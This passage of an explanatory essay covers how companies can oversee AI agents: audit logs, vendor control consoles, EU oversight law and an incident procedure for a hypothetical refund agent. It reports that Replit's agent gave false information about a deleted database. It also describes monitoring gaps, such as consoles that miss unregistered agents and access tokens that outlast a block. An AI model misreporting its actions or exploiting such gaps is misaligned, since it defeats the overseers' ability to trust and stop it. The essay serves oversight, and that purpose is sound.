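In security, an insider risk is a person with legitimate access who could misuse it or make a serious mistake. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to think of AI models the same way (Nadella, 2026). He argues that engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular code but can't do the same for a model. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, but argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can err or fall under someone else's control. Companies have long managed employees in that position by checking identities,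 limiting privileges and keeping logs.

Nadella therefore wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that the company, not the model, controls what the model can access and do. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella writes that models can test each other, but a company that relies on this may end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model checks another.

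Microsoft sells software for much of this, so it benefits from the argument. The comparison with employees is also imperfect, because an employee who wipes a database has to fear for her job, and she can't delete thousands of files in seconds. But both differences are reasons to limit agents more strictly than people.

The main argument against heavy supervision is that it removes the savings that justified the agent. Staff time costs the retailer about $50 an hour, so approving all 7,000 decisions would cost about $11,700 a month, four-fifths of the roughly $14,600 the agent saves before any checking. Routine mistakes cost the retailer $10,000 a month in total, so approval would cost more than it saved on them even if staff caught every one.

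I find this objection convincing against permanently requiring approval for small refunds, but much weaker against the rest of Nadella's list. A payment limit or a stop button costs about the same whether the agent handles 1,000 requests or 10,000. Requiring full approval for the first month or two can also be worth the cost, because the retailer gets evidence about the agent before relying on it.

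Whether staff should approve larger refunds is less clear. If the 1,000 refunds between $100 and $200 include 20 mistakes averaging $150, staff who catch 60% of them save $1,800 for about $1,700 of work. Because the margin is only about $100, the retailer should examine its own mistakes before setting the limit.

### What a log must hold

Suppose the customer with the split boots writes again in three months to complain that the retailer refunded the wrong order. To reconstruct the decision, an employee needs:

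- the original email and photograph, including any text that a person wouldn't see
- the versions of the model, instructions and refund policy in use that day
- every tool call, with its time, inputs and result
- the account the agent used, and the outcome of each permission check
- the name of anyone who approved the refund, and what that person saw on the screen
- the reference numbers of the payment and the accounting entry

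Without the policy version, the employee couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or correctly followed a rule that the retailer later changed. She would also need the search results to know whether the agent had seen both orders or only one. Running the case again wouldn't answer either question, because the agent can respond differently each time and the order records may have changed.

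Asking the agent isn't a substitute either, because a model can give a convincing but false explanation of what happened, as Lemkin discovered when Replit's agent gave false information about the deleted database. Nadella wants a company to be able to retrace an outcome from records that people can read and nobody can alter, without relying on the model's account. A model's written reasoning is useful to keep, but he doesn't consider it dependable on its own.

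The log will contain customers' names, addresses and photographs, so the retailer needs to limit who can read it and decide when to delete it.

### What control consoles record and can stop

The large vendors' consoles differ in how much they capture. Their features change between releases, so the table lists only the main functions the vendors have described.

| Product | What it records | What it can stop |
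|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Registered agents, their identities and permissions, and activity that reaches Microsoft's audit tools | An agent's access to company resources and other agents |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | An inventory of agents and models, with their owners, approvals and risks | Agents on ServiceNow's platform, and others where the connection allows it |
| SAP's agent hub and Agent Gateway | A list of SAP's and other companies' agents, and requests that pass through the gateway | Requests to SAP's agents, but not the outside agent that sent them |
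| Salesforce's Agentforce monitoring tools | Each session's messages, steps, actions and calls to the model | An Agentforce agent, which an administrator can deactivate |

In October, SAP vice president Ted Way explained the idea behind the company's gateway: "Open protocols need governed doors" (Dotson, 2026, *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents*). Such a gateway shows SAP who connects and what they request, but not what an outside agent does elsewhere.

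The same limit applies to any console marketed as covering rivals' agents. Somebody can register a rival's agent by hand, or the console can read a list from the rival's platform, but this only records that the agent exists. The console shows the agent's individual steps only if the rival shares its log or the requests pass through the console vendor's own software. If the refund agent runs on Salesforce, for example, Agent 365 might list it while the customer's email and the search results stay in Salesforce's records. If an employee runs an unregistered agent under her own login, the console may show only unusually high activity on her account.

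The retailer can use a console as an index of its agents, but not as a replacement for the logs it exports from each platform.

Stopping an agent can also mean several things. A console may prevent an agent from signing in again without ending the task already under way. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Some connected systems can reject them sooner, but others accept them until they expire. In that time, the refund agent could settle another 10 to 15 cases at its normal pace, and a runaway agent could settle many more. The fastest way to stop the refunds is probably through the payment software, which can immediately refuse every request from the agent's account.

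### Human-oversight duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets human-oversight duties for businesses that use AI systems it classes as high-risk. The refund agent almost certainly isn't one. An agent that screened job applicants, evaluated employees or assessed people's creditworthiness usually would be. A business that uses such a system has to:

- follow the instructions of the company that supplied it
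- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how the system works, and suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell employees and their representatives before it uses the system at work

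It generally also has to tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, but the supplier has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can override or stop it, and can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. An employee who has to review 300 approvals in a morning is unlikely to meet that standard.

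These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts. A three-year contract for a recruitment agent signed this winter will still be running in December 2027, so the buyer should ask before signing whether the product can keep the logs and let staff override it.

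The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already generally bars companies from fully automating decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions require safeguards, such as the right to human review. Refusing a loan is significant enough to fall under the rule, but refusing an $80 refund probably isn't. Adding an employee who approves everything may not exempt a company from the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

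In Australia, organisations that use software for significant decisions about people will face new transparency duties from 10 December 2026, White reports.

### An incident procedure for the refund agent

Suppose a model update makes the agent read "3/11" as 11 March instead of 3 November. It begins refusing valid claims because it calculates that the 30 days ran out months ago. On the second day, a tripling in refusals triggers an alert.

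1. **Stop.** The employee on duty blocks the agent in the payment software, disables its account and sends all new requests to staff. She shouldn't need a manager's permission, because a false alarm costs a few hours of staff time. She also lists the cases the agent had only half finished, since a payment may have gone through without an accounting entry.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Before anyone changes the instructions or restarts the agent, the retailer copies the logs from the agent platform and from the order, payment and accounting systems. It suspends automatic deletion and asks the vendor to keep its own records, including the exact model version.
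3. **Undo.** Staff search the logs for every refusal since the update, because many of the affected shoppers won't have complained. They pay the valid claims and correct the accounts with new entries, so the original mistakes stay visible. They can't unsend the refusal letters. If the agent had paid too much instead, asking hundreds of customers to return small sums might cost more than it recovered.
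4. **Notify.** The retailer writes to the affected shoppers and tells the vendor and, if it may claim, its insurer. If the fault had exposed personal data, EU law would generally give the retailer 72 hours from discovering it to inform the data-protection authority. The procedure should list named people and telephone numbers, so that an urgent warning doesn't sit in a general mailbox as OpenAI's did.
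5. **Retest.** Once the vendor has fixed the fault or restored the old model, the retailer adds several ambiguous dates to its test cases and runs the whole test again. It also checks whether an earlier alert could have caught the problem on the first day. The agent then returns to stage 1, with staff approving every payment and refusal.
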